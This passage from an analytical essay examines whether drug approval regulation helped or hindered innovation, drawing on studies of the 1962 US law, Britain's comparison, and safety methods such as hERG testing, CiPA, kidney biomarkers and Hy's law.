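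The gate does better in this example only because it puts more money at stake. A company that expected to pay $1,000 million for harm would make the same choices without a gate. In practice, companies seldom expect to pay for all the harm they do, since victims may be unable to prove the cause and, as Katz notes, a judgment may exceed what the company owns. The gate also gives a much weaker incentive if copies arrive quickly. If approval were worth only $100 million, the company would spend $35 million on safety, and the invention would be worth $25 million to it.

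### What a gate doesn't reward

The example assumes that every improvement in safety raises the chance of approval. Suppose instead that the regulator approves any product once the company has removed 95% of its original danger. The company would spend $150 million to meet this standard without the invention and $75 million with it. It would still have a good reason to invent, but the invention would only save it money and wouldn't make its customers any safer.

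Porter and van der Linde make the same criticism of fixed emissions limits, which they say tend to "freeze a status quo" until the next regulation. A tax on each unit of pollution avoids this because every further reduction saves the company money, but no government can tax a side effect that nobody has discovered. Regulators can raise the pass mark as methods improve, but a company that expects this has a reason to keep its improvements to itself. Jaffe and Palmer credit this point to a 1978 paper by McCain.

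Drug approval is a little more flexible than that. Katz cites two scholars who point out that regulators will accept serious side effects in a drug that saves lives but not in "yet another beta blocker", a common type of heart drug. The standard therefore rises somewhat as better treatments arrive. Some companies have also run more trials than the FDA required, hoping to gain an advantage over competing drugs.

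Another problem is that companies have to satisfy the test, which may not be a good measure of the harm. In the worked example, the invention would be worth the same $83 million if it improved the test results but left the product as dangerous as before. A company that paid for actual harm would gain nothing from such an invention. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives real cases in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Volkswagen fraudulently evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, but honest compliance can go wrong as well. When US regulators first required medicine bottles that children couldn't open, many adults struggled with them too and left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they endangered children and smaller adults.

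A testing requirement can also keep out small companies and products for small markets. Suppose that approval of some product is worth $200 million. By the same formulas as before, the company would spend $69 million on safety and expect a profit of $81 million. If the regulator also required $100 million of trials for every product, the company would abandon this one, while a product worth $1,000 million would still be well worth developing. Small companies would also have the problem of raising the $100 million in advance. Katz notes that the drug industry became more concentrated as regulation increased, though this is only a correlation. If small companies would have produced some of the safety inventions, a costly testing requirement could prevent some of the innovation that its supporters expect it to encourage.

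This reasoning assumes that companies can choose their methods. They can under a performance standard, which sets the result to be reached, but not under a design standard, which prescribes the method. If the law required $150 million of specified tests, a company that invented a better method would still have to pay for those tests, so it would gain nothing from the invention. The Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre, warns that design standards often discourage or even outlaw new ways of complying. Porter and van der Linde, who favour regulation much more, agree that a law naming one technology as the best "almost guarantees that innovation will not occur".

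The two kinds of standard can be hard to tell apart. Jaffe and Palmer observe that American pollution laws rarely order a company to use a particular device. But officials often base the emission limit on what one device can achieve, and a company that installs that device gets its permit more easily. Drug approval mixes the two kinds. The FDA doesn't dictate a drug's chemistry, but it has long had firm expectations about the evidence, including animal tests. A drug company therefore has more freedom to invent a safer molecule than a better way to test whether a molecule is safe.

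## Did drug regulation raise or lower innovation as a whole?

The 1962 drug law probably reduced the number of new drugs in the United States, and the best comparison suggests it roughly doubled the cost of developing each one. The size of the effect is uncertain because science, medicine and public opinion also changed in those years. Some economists think strict review also made the strongest companies stronger, but the evidence for that is weaker.

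### Before and after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single compound that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The law need not have caused this fall, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without it. He assumed that companies want to have a certain number of drugs available, N*, which rises with the number of prescriptions and with spending on doctors. Each year they close part of the gap between N* and the number already introduced, N. The number of new drugs in a year is then

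n = k(N* − N).

He estimated k at about two-thirds using data for 1948–1962. He then entered the figures for prescriptions and doctors from later years, and the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

The model fits the earlier years well, including a slump from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But it is based on only 15 yearly observations, and it predicts the number of new drugs from demand alone. If chemists had used up the easy discoveries by 1962, people would still have wanted drugs, so the model would still have predicted about 41 a year. Peltzman would then have wrongly attributed the shortfall to the law.

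### Did the law only remove drugs that didn't work?

Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so part of the fall could be a success. Peltzman checked this in several ways.

He first compared hospitals, which often choose drugs by expert committee, with ordinary buyers. A year after launch, the new drugs of 1960–62 had 14.0% of sales in their classes outside hospitals but only 5.6% inside them. For drugs launched after the law, both figures were just under 5%. By the fourth year, the hospital share of the 1960–62 drugs had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% outside. Hospitals had apparently been slow to adopt good drugs, so the first-year gap did not show that the law had removed drugs that only naive buyers wanted.

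He also used evaluations by the American Medical Association. Of 80 drugs from 1960–62 that it had assessed, he classed 16 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. Of 94 drugs from 1964–70, he classed only 9 that way. The proportion of doubtful drugs may have halved, although with such small numbers the drop could be due to chance.

Even so, doubtful drugs are too few to explain the fall. Removing a fifth of 41.5 drugs a year leaves 33. If we also assume that the 31 drugs from 1960–62 that the association had not assessed were all useless, 24 a year remain, which is still well above 16. These figures may still include some drugs that did not work, because the association relied on published research and no law required controlled trials before 1962.

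Peltzman then estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and paid about $50 million more because there was less competition. In return, they saved at most $100–150 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that because people soon stop buying drugs that disappoint them. He concluded that the law was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

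This valuation assumes that doctors and patients learn from experience what a drug is worth. If Katz is right that patients often can't tell whether a medicine helped them, steady sales are weak evidence that it did. So the count of missing drugs is more reliable than the estimate of their value.

### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed five possible explanations for the decline:

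- The new regulation made drugs more expensive and riskier to develop.
- Only marginal or ineffective drugs had disappeared.
- The discoveries of the 1950s had used up the best research opportunities.
- Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious.
- Advances in toxicology had led to more safety testing, which companies would have done anyway.

The economist Martin Baily had already tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of running out of opportunities for new drugs. He used the number of drugs introduced in earlier years to measure how many opportunities were gone, and found that both effects mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the estimated effect of lost opportunities almost disappeared, so Baily's measure was evidently unreliable.

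They turned instead to Britain, which began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. British companies drew on the same science as American ones, and thalidomide had harmed British children. The exhaustion of research opportunities, caution after thalidomide and better toxicology should therefore have affected both countries, while the requirement to prove efficacy mainly affected the United States.

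The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to market per $100 million of research spending (in 1963 dollars), assuming that a drug appears about five years after the spending.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, output per dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of two. In more elaborate versions of this calculation, the law raised the cost per drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The last row also fits this explanation, since output per dollar fell faster in Britain than in the United States after Britain tightened its own rules.

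Grabowski and colleagues tried to make their estimate conservative by attributing none of the British decline to regulation, although British companies also had to satisfy the FDA if they wanted to sell in America. But other problems could make the estimate too high. The starting point covers only two years, and the number of new drugs varied a lot from year to year. Also, only America required proof that a drug worked, so an ineffective drug could count as a success for Britain and a failure for America.

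A British scheme that began in 1957 also let companies charge the National Health Service higher prices for new medicines for three years, to recover the cost of research done in Britain (Godley, Buckley and Joseph, 2025, *Techno-nationalism and capability development in the global pharmaceuticals industry, 1918–1970*). If this led companies to do better research, British productivity held up for reasons unrelated to drug review. Grabowski and colleagues considered British price controls but saw little reason for them to affect the number of drugs produced per pound of research.

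### Comparing classes of drug

Wiggins (1979), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, used data from the 1970s to compare classes of drugs within the United States. He estimated how regulation affected the number of drugs that came from a given amount of research, and then how it affected the amount of research. The second step matters because Grabowski and colleagues measured only output per dollar. If regulation also led companies to do less research by making it less profitable, the number of new drugs would have fallen by more than output per dollar did.

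Comparing drug classes helps because a scare that affected all drugs equally can't explain why one class did worse than another. Researchers can also look for exhaustion in each class separately. Wiggins did this for the years around 1962 and concluded that factors other than regulation had started the decline. This fits the timing, since the slump began in 1959, three years before the law. But the law could still have prolonged it.

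The exhaustion of easy discoveries is a problem for this method too. Grabowski and colleagues point out that it is presumably much easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does. Where proof is difficult, the biology may be difficult too, in which case slow approval and slow discovery would go together even if regulators had no effect on discovery.

The British comparison is probably the most informative of the three because it at least measures a decline that happened without the American law. A doubling of the cost per drug is a reasonable but imprecise estimate for the 1960s.

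### Large companies gained sales

The effect differed greatly between companies. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) again used British trends as the comparison, but divided American companies by how much they spent on research. Small companies suffered what Thomas called "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines, and apparently gained more in sales from reduced competition than they lost from lower research productivity.

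We would expect this if every drug needs expensive trials regardless of its sales, as in the worked example, where a $100 million requirement made a small product unprofitable. It also makes the success of large drug companies since 1962 poor evidence that regulation made them inventive. Tegmark's examples of Novartis, Pfizer and Moderna all succeeded under approval regulation, and a list of successful companies leaves out any that never got started.

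Regulation also protected established drugs from copies. Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an old drug had to run extensive human trials, even if the patent had expired (Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues, *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*). In 1980 such copies had only 2% of the American drug market. The approval system therefore raised the cost of inventing a drug but also increased the reward, which may be one reason the industry kept investing. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic study, estimates that making copies easier to sell discourages innovation, but that consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose from reduced innovation.

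### Did strict review make British companies stronger?

In 1994, Thomas made a more favourable case for regulation. As Cockburn and colleagues report it, the number of new drugs launched in Britain fell sharply after the country tightened its rules in 1971. Several smaller and weaker companies left the market, and minor products made for local sale became less common. The strongest British companies gradually turned to more ambitious drugs that they could sell around the world. France's rules were much less demanding, and French companies never played a major international role.

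On this account, a strict rule works by making mediocre products unprofitable. If a company must pay for large trials of any new drug, it has little reason to develop a slight variation on an existing one. This is close to Porter and van der Linde's argument that strict rules lead to more innovation than lax ones.

British companies did well. Ten of the world's 35 leading prescription drugs in 1995 came from British discoveries, more than from any other country, according to Godley and colleagues. But they mostly credit the health service's pricing scheme, which favoured drugs that would also sell abroad and gave companies little reason to make small improvements. Thomas himself thought the scheme had a profound effect.

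The timing supports them, since British-owned companies increased their research spending from about £5.5 million in 1961 to £24 million in 1970, before the stricter law took effect. Earlier rules may have contributed, because Godley and colleagues also say that the safety requirements of the 1960s raised the cost of research and prompted less successful companies to withdraw. The pricing scheme and the safety rules seem to have had similar effects, so we can't tell from British experience alone how much each contributed.

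Comparing more countries doesn't solve the problem, because they differed in many other ways. Italy didn't grant patents on medicines themselves until 1978, and Japan didn't until 1976. Medical schools in continental Europe tended to put patient care ahead of research. Germany doesn't fit Thomas's argument well, because its drug review was also less demanding than Britain's, yet its companies were among the world's leaders. Britain spent less public money on medical research than France or Germany, so generous public funding doesn't explain the success of British companies.

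The average quality of drugs can also rise without any company becoming more inventive. If a country has five companies that develop important drugs and five that develop minor ones, and the second five close, the average drug becomes more important even though the remaining companies have done nothing new. To show that regulation improved innovation, we would need evidence that it caused the surviving companies to change their research. Thomas describes such a change, but the pricing scheme could also have caused it.

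The one comparison in his study has many possible explanations, so it is weak evidence of causation. It does count against the view that strict review must ruin a drug industry.

### The long fall in drugs per research dollar

New drugs have become more expensive to develop, and in 2012 Jack Scannell and his co-authors called this trend "Eroom's law". The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the decades-long trend of computer chips becoming cheaper and more powerful. Scannell returned to the subject in a later essay for the OECD.

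The industry's own estimates of the cost of a new drug, produced by DiMasi, doubled about every ten years between 1991 and 2016, after adjusting for inflation. These estimates include the cost of capital.

The 1962 law can explain only a small part of such a long trend. A single change in the law should cause one large drop, followed by a period of adjustment. A cost that doubles every ten years doubles six times in sixty years, so if the law doubled the cost of a drug, it would account for only one of those six doublings. Grabowski and colleagues also estimated, though imprecisely, that American output per research dollar was already falling by about 10% a year in the late 1950s. In Britain, which then had no formal requirement to prove efficacy, it fell by about 15% a year in the 1960s.

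Regulators could also have raised the cost gradually. The FDA took about 7 months on average to approve a new drug before 1962 and 27 months by 1967. But Grabowski and colleagues attributed only a little over a third of the rise in cost per drug during that first decade to regulation. The share is harder to estimate for later decades because most countries tightened their rules, which left researchers without a lightly regulated country for comparison.

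Munos (2009), who worked at the drug company Eli Lilly, studied the roughly 1,200 new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950. He found that companies' output had been essentially constant, and suggested that the way they organised research had reached its limits. His result is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's. Munos's count averages about 20 drugs a year, but the list that Peltzman used has about 500 drugs from 1951 to 1962, or about 40 a year. The two lists presumably define a new drug differently. If Munos's is better, the fall in new drugs that economists have tried to explain since 1973 was smaller than they thought, though output per dollar still declined because spending rose.

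FDA approvals have since recovered, from about 22 a year in 2001–2010 to about 36 a year in 2009–2018. For the cost per drug to have kept doubling every ten years, inflation-adjusted research spending would have had to almost triple in the roughly eight years between those periods. That seems unlikely, so the long decline in productivity has probably slowed or stopped. Since the FDA still requires proof of safety and efficacy, the recovery suggests that the requirement itself does not force productivity down year after year, though faster review may have helped.

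It is too early to see the effect of the newest AI systems in these figures. Scannell expected AI to make only a modest difference to drug discovery in the near term, but he relied on work published up to 2021, and AI has improved a great deal since. Human trials typically take about seven years, so few drugs designed with the AI models of 2025 or 2026 can have reached the market.

### Safety inventions are missing from the count

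Nearly all of these studies count new drugs, and a new drug is not necessarily a safer one. Peltzman set the law's effects on safety aside in his 1973 article. He dealt with unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs in a separate study, and concluded that including them made the law look worse. That conclusion is about which drugs reached patients, so it doesn't show whether companies invented better ways of preventing harm.

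A safety invention can even look like a loss of innovation if innovation is measured by counting new drugs. Suppose a new test reveals that two of a company's ten promising drugs damage the liver, so the company sells only the other eight. Patients are better off, but the count of new drugs falls by 20%. The programme that now prevents pregnant women from taking thalidomide would add nothing to the count, because thalidomide is an old drug.

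The fifth explanation on Grabowski and colleagues' list raises the same problem. Dr Pettinga, a scientist at Eli Lilly, had argued that studies of poisoning and birth defects had become much more sophisticated and costly, and that companies would have adopted them even if they hadn't been required to. If he was right, some of the measured decline in productivity came from spending more on better safety methods.

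The number of new drugs could therefore have fallen while the number of safety inventions rose. It could also have fallen because companies spent their money on routine tests and invented less of everything. To find out which happened, we have to look at who developed the safety methods and why.

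## Did testing requirements produce new ways of finding drug harms?

Testing requirements have helped produce new ways of finding drug harms, although most of the underlying science came from elsewhere. The best example is a test for drugs that disturb the heartbeat, which became cheap and routine as regulators began asking every company about the problem. But companies developed several of the newer methods with their rivals rather than in competition with them. It is also doubtful that fewer drugs now fail because they are toxic.

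### Drugs that disturbed the heartbeat

Terfenadine, an antihistamine known in the United States as Seldane, went on sale in 1982. In rare cases it caused torsades de pointes, a rapid, abnormal heart rhythm that can be fatal.

Heart muscle cells discharge electrically at each beat and recharge before the next. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram runs from the start of the discharge to the end of the recharging. To recharge, the cells let potassium out through a channel encoded by the hERG gene. A drug that blocks this channel slows the recharging and lengthens the QT interval, which makes torsades more likely. Researchers discovered the channel's importance through an inherited heart disorder, as *Early identification of hERG liability in drug discovery programs* recounts. They found that mutations in hERG could cause the disorder and that drugs that block the channel could have a similar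 effect.

Terfenadine had passed the FDA's review, so the general requirement to show that a drug was safe had not revealed the danger. Pater (2005) writes in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment* that cardiologists measured electrocardiograms during the drug's development, allegedly by eye and with callipers, and missed the change.

Between 1997 and 2001, terfenadine and at least three other drugs left the market because of torsades, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*, a 2026 review. The others included cisapride (for heartburn), astemizole (another antihistamine) and grepafloxacin (an antibiotic). *Prediction of hERG inhibition of drug discovery compounds using biomimetic HPLC measurements* counts torsades as the cause of about a third of all drug withdrawals from 1990 to 2006.

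Regulators and drug companies from several countries agree on guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). In May 2005 it finalised two on this problem, S7B and E14. S7B calls for laboratory tests of whether a drug blocks the hERG channel and animal tests of whether it lengthens the QT interval. E14 calls for evidence from people, which at first usually meant a dedicated trial called a thorough QT study.

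Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, describe how such a trial works. Healthy volunteers take the drug at a dose that produces the highest blood levels likely in any patient. For comparison, volunteers also take a placebo and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval slightly. If the trial doesn't detect moxifloxacin's effect, it isn't sensitive enough to clear the new drug. The drug passes if the researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, an average increase in the QT interval of 10 milliseconds or more. A drug that fails can still win approval, but the company usually has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. The dedicated trial costs $1–4 million, according to *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*.

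### A cheap test at the start of drug design

The laboratory test is far cheaper. A technician adds a compound to cells that carry the hERG channel and measures how much current still flows. The result is usually a safety margin, which is the ratio of the concentration that blocks half the current to the highest concentration expected in a patient's blood. A margin of 100 means the concentration in a patient's blood would have to be 100 times the highest expected level to block half the current.

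Machines can now do this on a large scale. *High-Throughput Chemical Screening and Structure-Based Models to Predict hERG Inhibition* describes how researchers from Tox21, an American government collaboration, tested more than 7,600 chemicals at 15 concentrations, three times each. More than 500 inhibited the hERG channel, and the researchers used the results to build computer models that predict the effect from a chemical's structure.

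Companies must do a hERG test before they first give a drug to a person, but they typically do it much earlier, while chemists can still choose among many versions of the molecule (*On the potential of in vitro organ-chip models*). A chemist who learns that one version blocks the hERG channel can try another, so the test helps companies design drugs as well as reject them. *Rehabilitating drug-induced long-QT promoters* applies the same idea to a drug that had already failed, using computer models to design variants of cisapride that keep its benefits without blocking the channel. Ji and colleagues say that companies have become better at avoiding molecules likely to block the channel.

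From 2005 until at least 2021, no new drug left the market because it delayed the heart's recharging, a problem that had recently caused a third of withdrawals. This is the strongest evidence in the drug record of a safety improvement that depended on new methods.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the guidelines. All four drugs had left the market by 2001, years before the ICH finalised the guidelines in 2005. By then researchers understood the cause, and *Cardiovascular safety pharmacology* reports that a 2003 review of published data recommended a 30-fold safety margin. Any company that had seen terfenadine leave the market had reason to screen its own drugs, even without a guideline. Pater notes that regulators had been paying more attention to the QT interval since the late 1980s, so regulatory pressure also began before 2005. And because the guidelines were international,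 we can't repeat the comparison that Grabowski and colleagues made for the 1962 law, between the United States and a less regulated country.

The rules probably contributed human trials and a predictable penalty, neither of which would have come from withdrawals and lawsuits. Companies have little reason of their own to look for rare side effects in a promising drug, but E14 required them to do so in human trials. The penalty was delay or refusal of approval, and heart problems were the FDA's leading safety reason for either between 2000 and 2012 (*Cellular imaging*). A company that expects the regulator to ask about hERG can save a great deal of money by testing the drug on cells in a dish.

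### Safe drugs that failed the test

Verapamil, an established heart drug, blocks the hERG channel strongly but does not cause torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects offset each other. A company that developed verapamil today and looked only at hERG might well abandon it.

The guidelines called for tests of two warning signs of torsades, hERG blocking and QT prolongation, rather than of torsades itself. A bad result on either often led companies to drop a drug, according to *Nonclinical cardiovascular safety of pitolisant*, even though the size of the QT effect is a poor guide to the risk. The FDA's research division acknowledges in *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* that the 2005 methods "lacked specificity" and that companies dropped drugs as a result, "sometimes unnecessarily".

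Nobody knows how many good drugs patients lost in this way, because a drug that a company drops early never reaches the trials that could show it is safe. The drugs already on sale give a rough idea of how imprecise the warning sign is. About 15% of them can lengthen the QT interval, but only 4% carry a known risk of torsades. If the 4% are all among the 15%, a rule that rejected every drug that can lengthen the QT interval would remove nearly three drugs without a known torsades risk for every one with it. The ratio among new compounds could be quite different, because the drugs on sale have already been through a selection process.

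Some of the drop in withdrawals may therefore have come from rejecting a whole class of molecules, dangerous or not. That still protects patients from torsades, but it deprives them of some treatments and takes less ingenuity than identifying the dangerous molecules.

### Replacing the dedicated trial

In 2013, after a workshop organised by the FDA, companies, academics and regulators began to develop a better set of tests under the name Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). It has four parts:

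1. Laboratory tests measure a drug's effect on several of the heart's channels, and not only on hERG.
2. A computer model of a human heart cell combines these effects to estimate the risk of torsades.
3. Researchers check the prediction in heart cells grown from human stem cells.
4. Electrocardiograms from the first human trials show whether the laboratory tests missed anything.

With these tests, a drug like verapamil should pass, because the model also accounts for the calcium channel. CiPA aimed to stop companies from dropping such drugs while still catching the dangerous ones.

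Meanwhile, the ICH found a cheaper way to get the human evidence. In Phase I, companies already give volunteers increasing doses of a new drug. If they also take good electrocardiograms, they can plot the change in the QT interval against the amount of drug in the blood and estimate the effect at any level a patient might reach. The ICH revised the guideline in December 2015 to allow this analysis to replace the dedicated trial. However, a company could normally omit moxifloxacin only if it tested at least twice the highest blood level expected in patients, which is not always possible.

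A further revision in 2022 relaxed that condition for drugs with a "double negative", meaning a low risk in the hERG test and no QT prolongation in a well-conducted animal study. For the antiviral drug Paxlovid, Pfizer measured the effect of the main ingredient, nirmatrelvir, in only ten healthy people, and reached 1.5 times the highest expected level rather than twice. But even at more than 44 times the highest expected level, nirmatrelvir blocked only 12% of the hERG current, and monkeys given twice the expected level showed no QT prolongation. The FDA still needed human data, but it accepted this small study, combined with the laboratory and animal results, in place of a thorough QT study.

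Ji and colleagues reviewed all 424 QT reports that the FDA assessed from 2016 to July 2024. Dedicated trials fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while the substitute based on early trials rose from 6% to 39%. Most of the fall had happened by 2017, so the 2015 revision contributed more to it than the 2022 revision. The number of dedicated trials stayed roughly constant because companies submitted more reports overall, but the new analysis cut the median number of volunteers in those trials by 35% to 67%, depending on the design.

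Companies were slower to use the new option than one might expect. Of 134 dedicated trials that began in 2016 or later, 72% came from companies that had not asked to use the substitute. When the others did ask, the FDA usually refused because their early trials had not reached high enough doses. (Companies that asked successfully would mostly be missing from this group, so it exaggerates how often the FDA refuses.)

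E14 did more to prompt this second round of invention than the first, because without it there would have been no dedicated trial to replace. This fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which companies look for cheaper ways to comply. The savings are well documented, but there is no comparable count of good drugs that companies would previously have dropped and now keep.

Companies also shared the cost of this work, and the FDA, which would have to accept the results, took part from the beginning. The cost-sharing is not surprising, because any company can use a test that regulators accept. Antihistamine makers could compete to sell a safer drug than terfenadine, but a company that paid to develop a test alone would save its competitors the same $1–4 million per drug.

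### Seven kidney markers

Companies have traditionally looked for kidney damage by measuring creatinine and urea, two waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Neither test is very sensitive, so an animal with damaged kidneys can have normal results, and neither shows which part of the kidney is damaged (*Proteomic Candidate Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity in the Rat*).

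Drug and biotechnology companies worked with academics, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency to find better tests through the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. In 2008 the two agencies accepted seven markers of kidney damage for use in animal studies, and Japan's regulator has also accepted them. *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children* lists them as KIM-1, albumin, total protein, β2-microglobulin, cystatin C, clusterin and trefoil factor-3. One advantage of these markers is that they help show which part of the kidney is damaged. KIM-1 indicates damage to the proximal tubule, where the kidney begins to process the fluid it has filtered, while total protein indicates damage to the filters.

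The agencies added another marker in 2016. In 2018 the FDA accepted a panel of six markers, some of them from the original list, for detecting kidney damage in healthy Phase I volunteers, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. The method thus took ten years to move from animals to the first stage of human trials.

No rule required companies to invent these markers. Companies wanted them anyway because a drug that fails early costs less. Regulators supplied a formal process for deciding whether a new marker was reliable, and the kidney markers were its first test case. This process was valuable mainly because approval regulation had created part of the obstacle that it removed. A company that uses an unfamiliar marker risks producing an alarming result that regulators don't know how to interpret, and official acceptance of the marker reduces that risk for every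 company.

The companies again pooled their work, and industry consortia assembled the data for the FDA. To validate a marker, researchers have to show that it rises with many kinds of kidney damage and stays low otherwise, which is easier with several companies' compounds than with one. The markers are a safety innovation because they find harm earlier, but their acceptance by regulators doesn't show that patients have suffered less kidney damage.

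### Hy's law

Liver damage is harder to foresee. *TAK-994 mechanistic investigation into drug-induced liver injury* reports that Takeda's experimental narcolepsy drug TAK-994 did well in a series of laboratory liver tests, and that rats and monkeys took high doses for six and nine months without liver damage. The drug then injured the livers of people in trials.

Companies therefore depend on human trials to find the problem, but fatal liver injury is usually too rare to appear in one. The physician Hyman Zimmerman noticed a helpful pattern: when a drug damaged liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, 10–50% of patients died of liver failure. The liver can normally clear much more bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, than it needs to, so if bilirubin builds up because of damaged cells, the damage must already be extensive.

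Researchers turned this observation into a rule that they call Hy's law. A patient meets it if three things are true:

- An enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells (ALT or AST) is above three times the normal upper limit.
- Bilirubin is above twice its normal upper limit.
- There is no other explanation, such as hepatitis or a blocked bile duct.

*Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins*, a European safety review, states that a drug will cause roughly one severe liver injury, meaning one that is fatal or requires a transplant, for every ten Hy's law cases. If a drug produces a Hy's law case in one patient in 1,500, we would expect it to cause severe injury in about one in 15,000, or 67 in a million. A trial that gives the drug to 3,000 patients has only an 18% chance of including a severe injury, but an 86% chance of including at least one Hy's law case. Companies can thus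 detect, without new equipment, a danger that their trials are too small to observe directly.

The FDA adopted the rule in its 2009 guidance on liver injury, decades after Zimmerman first described the pattern. Neither competition nor regulation produced the idea, and any company can use it for free. But regulators require the trials where it can be applied before they approve a drug. Makers of herbal supplements don't have to run any trials, so regulators typically can't look for the pattern before people buy the product (*Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives in Herbal and Dietary Supplement Associated Hepatotoxicity*).

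Hy's law also produces false alarms. Most patients who meet its criteria recover fully, according to *Biomarkers in DILI*. *A pharmacist-led framework for antibiotic-associated liver injury*, published in September 2026, reports that researchers are still revising the law for newer types of drug and for patients whose liver tests were abnormal before treatment.

### Did fewer drugs fail because of toxicity?

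The available figures don't show a clear fall in failures caused by toxicity, or even in late failures. We might expect at least the latter to fall if these methods generally worked well.

In 1991, companies abandoned drug candidates mainly because the body absorbed or processed them badly. A chart in *開発候補化合物の開発中止理由* (2009), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, shows that safety had become a more common reason by 2000. *A model-based assay design to reproduce in vivo patterns* attributes about 30% of failures in that period to unforeseen toxicity, citing the usual source, Kola and Landis's *Can the pharmaceutical industry reduce attrition rates?* (2004).

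Toxicity's share of failures can rise without drugs becoming more toxic. Suppose 100 drugs fail, 40 because of poor absorption, 20 because of toxicity and 40 for other reasons. If chemists solve 30 of the absorption problems and those drugs succeed, only 70 drugs fail. Toxicity's share rises from 20% to 29%, although the same 20 drugs are toxic.

*An analysis of the attrition of drug candidates* (Waring, Arrowsmith and colleagues, 2015) has the most detailed data, pooled from four rival companies, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer. Toxicity accounted for 211 (59%) of the 356 candidates that failed before human trials between 2000 and 2010, according to *MitoToxy assay*. *Why do so many promising compounds never become drugs?* (Magee, 2019), written for a group that defends animal research, gives the breakdown for all failures from 2006 to 2010. Laboratory and animal toxicology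 ended 40% of the candidates, harm to people in trials ended 8%, and 32% failed only because the company had lost interest in that area of medicine.

The table lists these results alongside AstraZeneca's review of its own projects, as BioPharma Dive summarises it, and three industry-wide surveys of later failures. The surveys are *Phase II failures*, *Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012*, and one cited in *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*.

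| Failures covered | Due to safety | Due to lack of efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, 2006–10, preclinical and early trials | 48% | 4% |
| AstraZeneca, 2005–10, Phase I | 62% | – |
| Industry, 2008–10, Phase II | 19% | 51% |
| Industry, 2011–12, Phase II to application | 28% | 56% |
| Industry, 2013–15, late stages | 24% | 52% |

In the four-company data, five-sixths of the safety failures happened before anyone had taken the drug. This doesn't prove that toxicity testing has moved earlier over time, because animal tests have always come before human trials. The late-stage figures do cover several periods, and they show no downward trend. The apparent rise from 19% to 28% could easily be chance, because the numbers are small, with only 17 safety failures in the first survey.

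All these figures exclude the compounds that companies reject before choosing a drug candidate. If a hERG screen eliminates a molecule in its first week, nobody records a failed drug. Waring and colleagues suspected that screening for hERG and for damage to DNA was increasingly stopping compounds at this stage. The best early tests may therefore have had a large effect that cannot be measured by surveying failed drugs.

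The categories are also unreliable. Roberts (2013), writing about AstraZeneca, points out that some drugs seem ineffective only because their toxicity prevents doctors from giving a high enough dose. Companies would record these as failures of efficacy, although a safer molecule might have worked.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period. It combined 32 studies and found that about 90% of drugs entering human trials failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. About 77% of failures had biological causes, but this category included poor efficacy and poor absorption as well as toxicity, so the figure doesn't show whether failures from toxicity declined. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and a critic objected that they had confused where drugs fail with why. They replied in *Six decades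 of evidence* that they had only compiled the reasons that earlier studies reported. Their data end in 2017. Companies have also moved on to harder diseases since the 1960s, so testing may have improved even though the failure rate was about the same in the 2010s. Still, the failure rates are evidence against the idea that six decades of compulsory testing made drug development steadily more reliable.

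### Would companies find harm early anyway?

Drug companies have strong financial reasons to find toxicity without being told to. The diabetes drug troglitazone was earning Warner-Lambert $750 million a year in 1998 and later left the market because of liver damage. When British regulators announced that its risks outweighed its benefits, the company's shares fell by 18.5%, a loss of about $10 billion (*Comprehensive Evaluation of Organotypic and Microphysiological Liver Models*). A drug that fails during development costs less, but still enough to matter. Roberts reports that AstraZeneca had stopped more than 20% of its candidates for safety reasons during formal animal toxicology. The company expected to halve that share by doing short toxicity studies and heart tests sooner, and saving money was one of the main reasons for the change.

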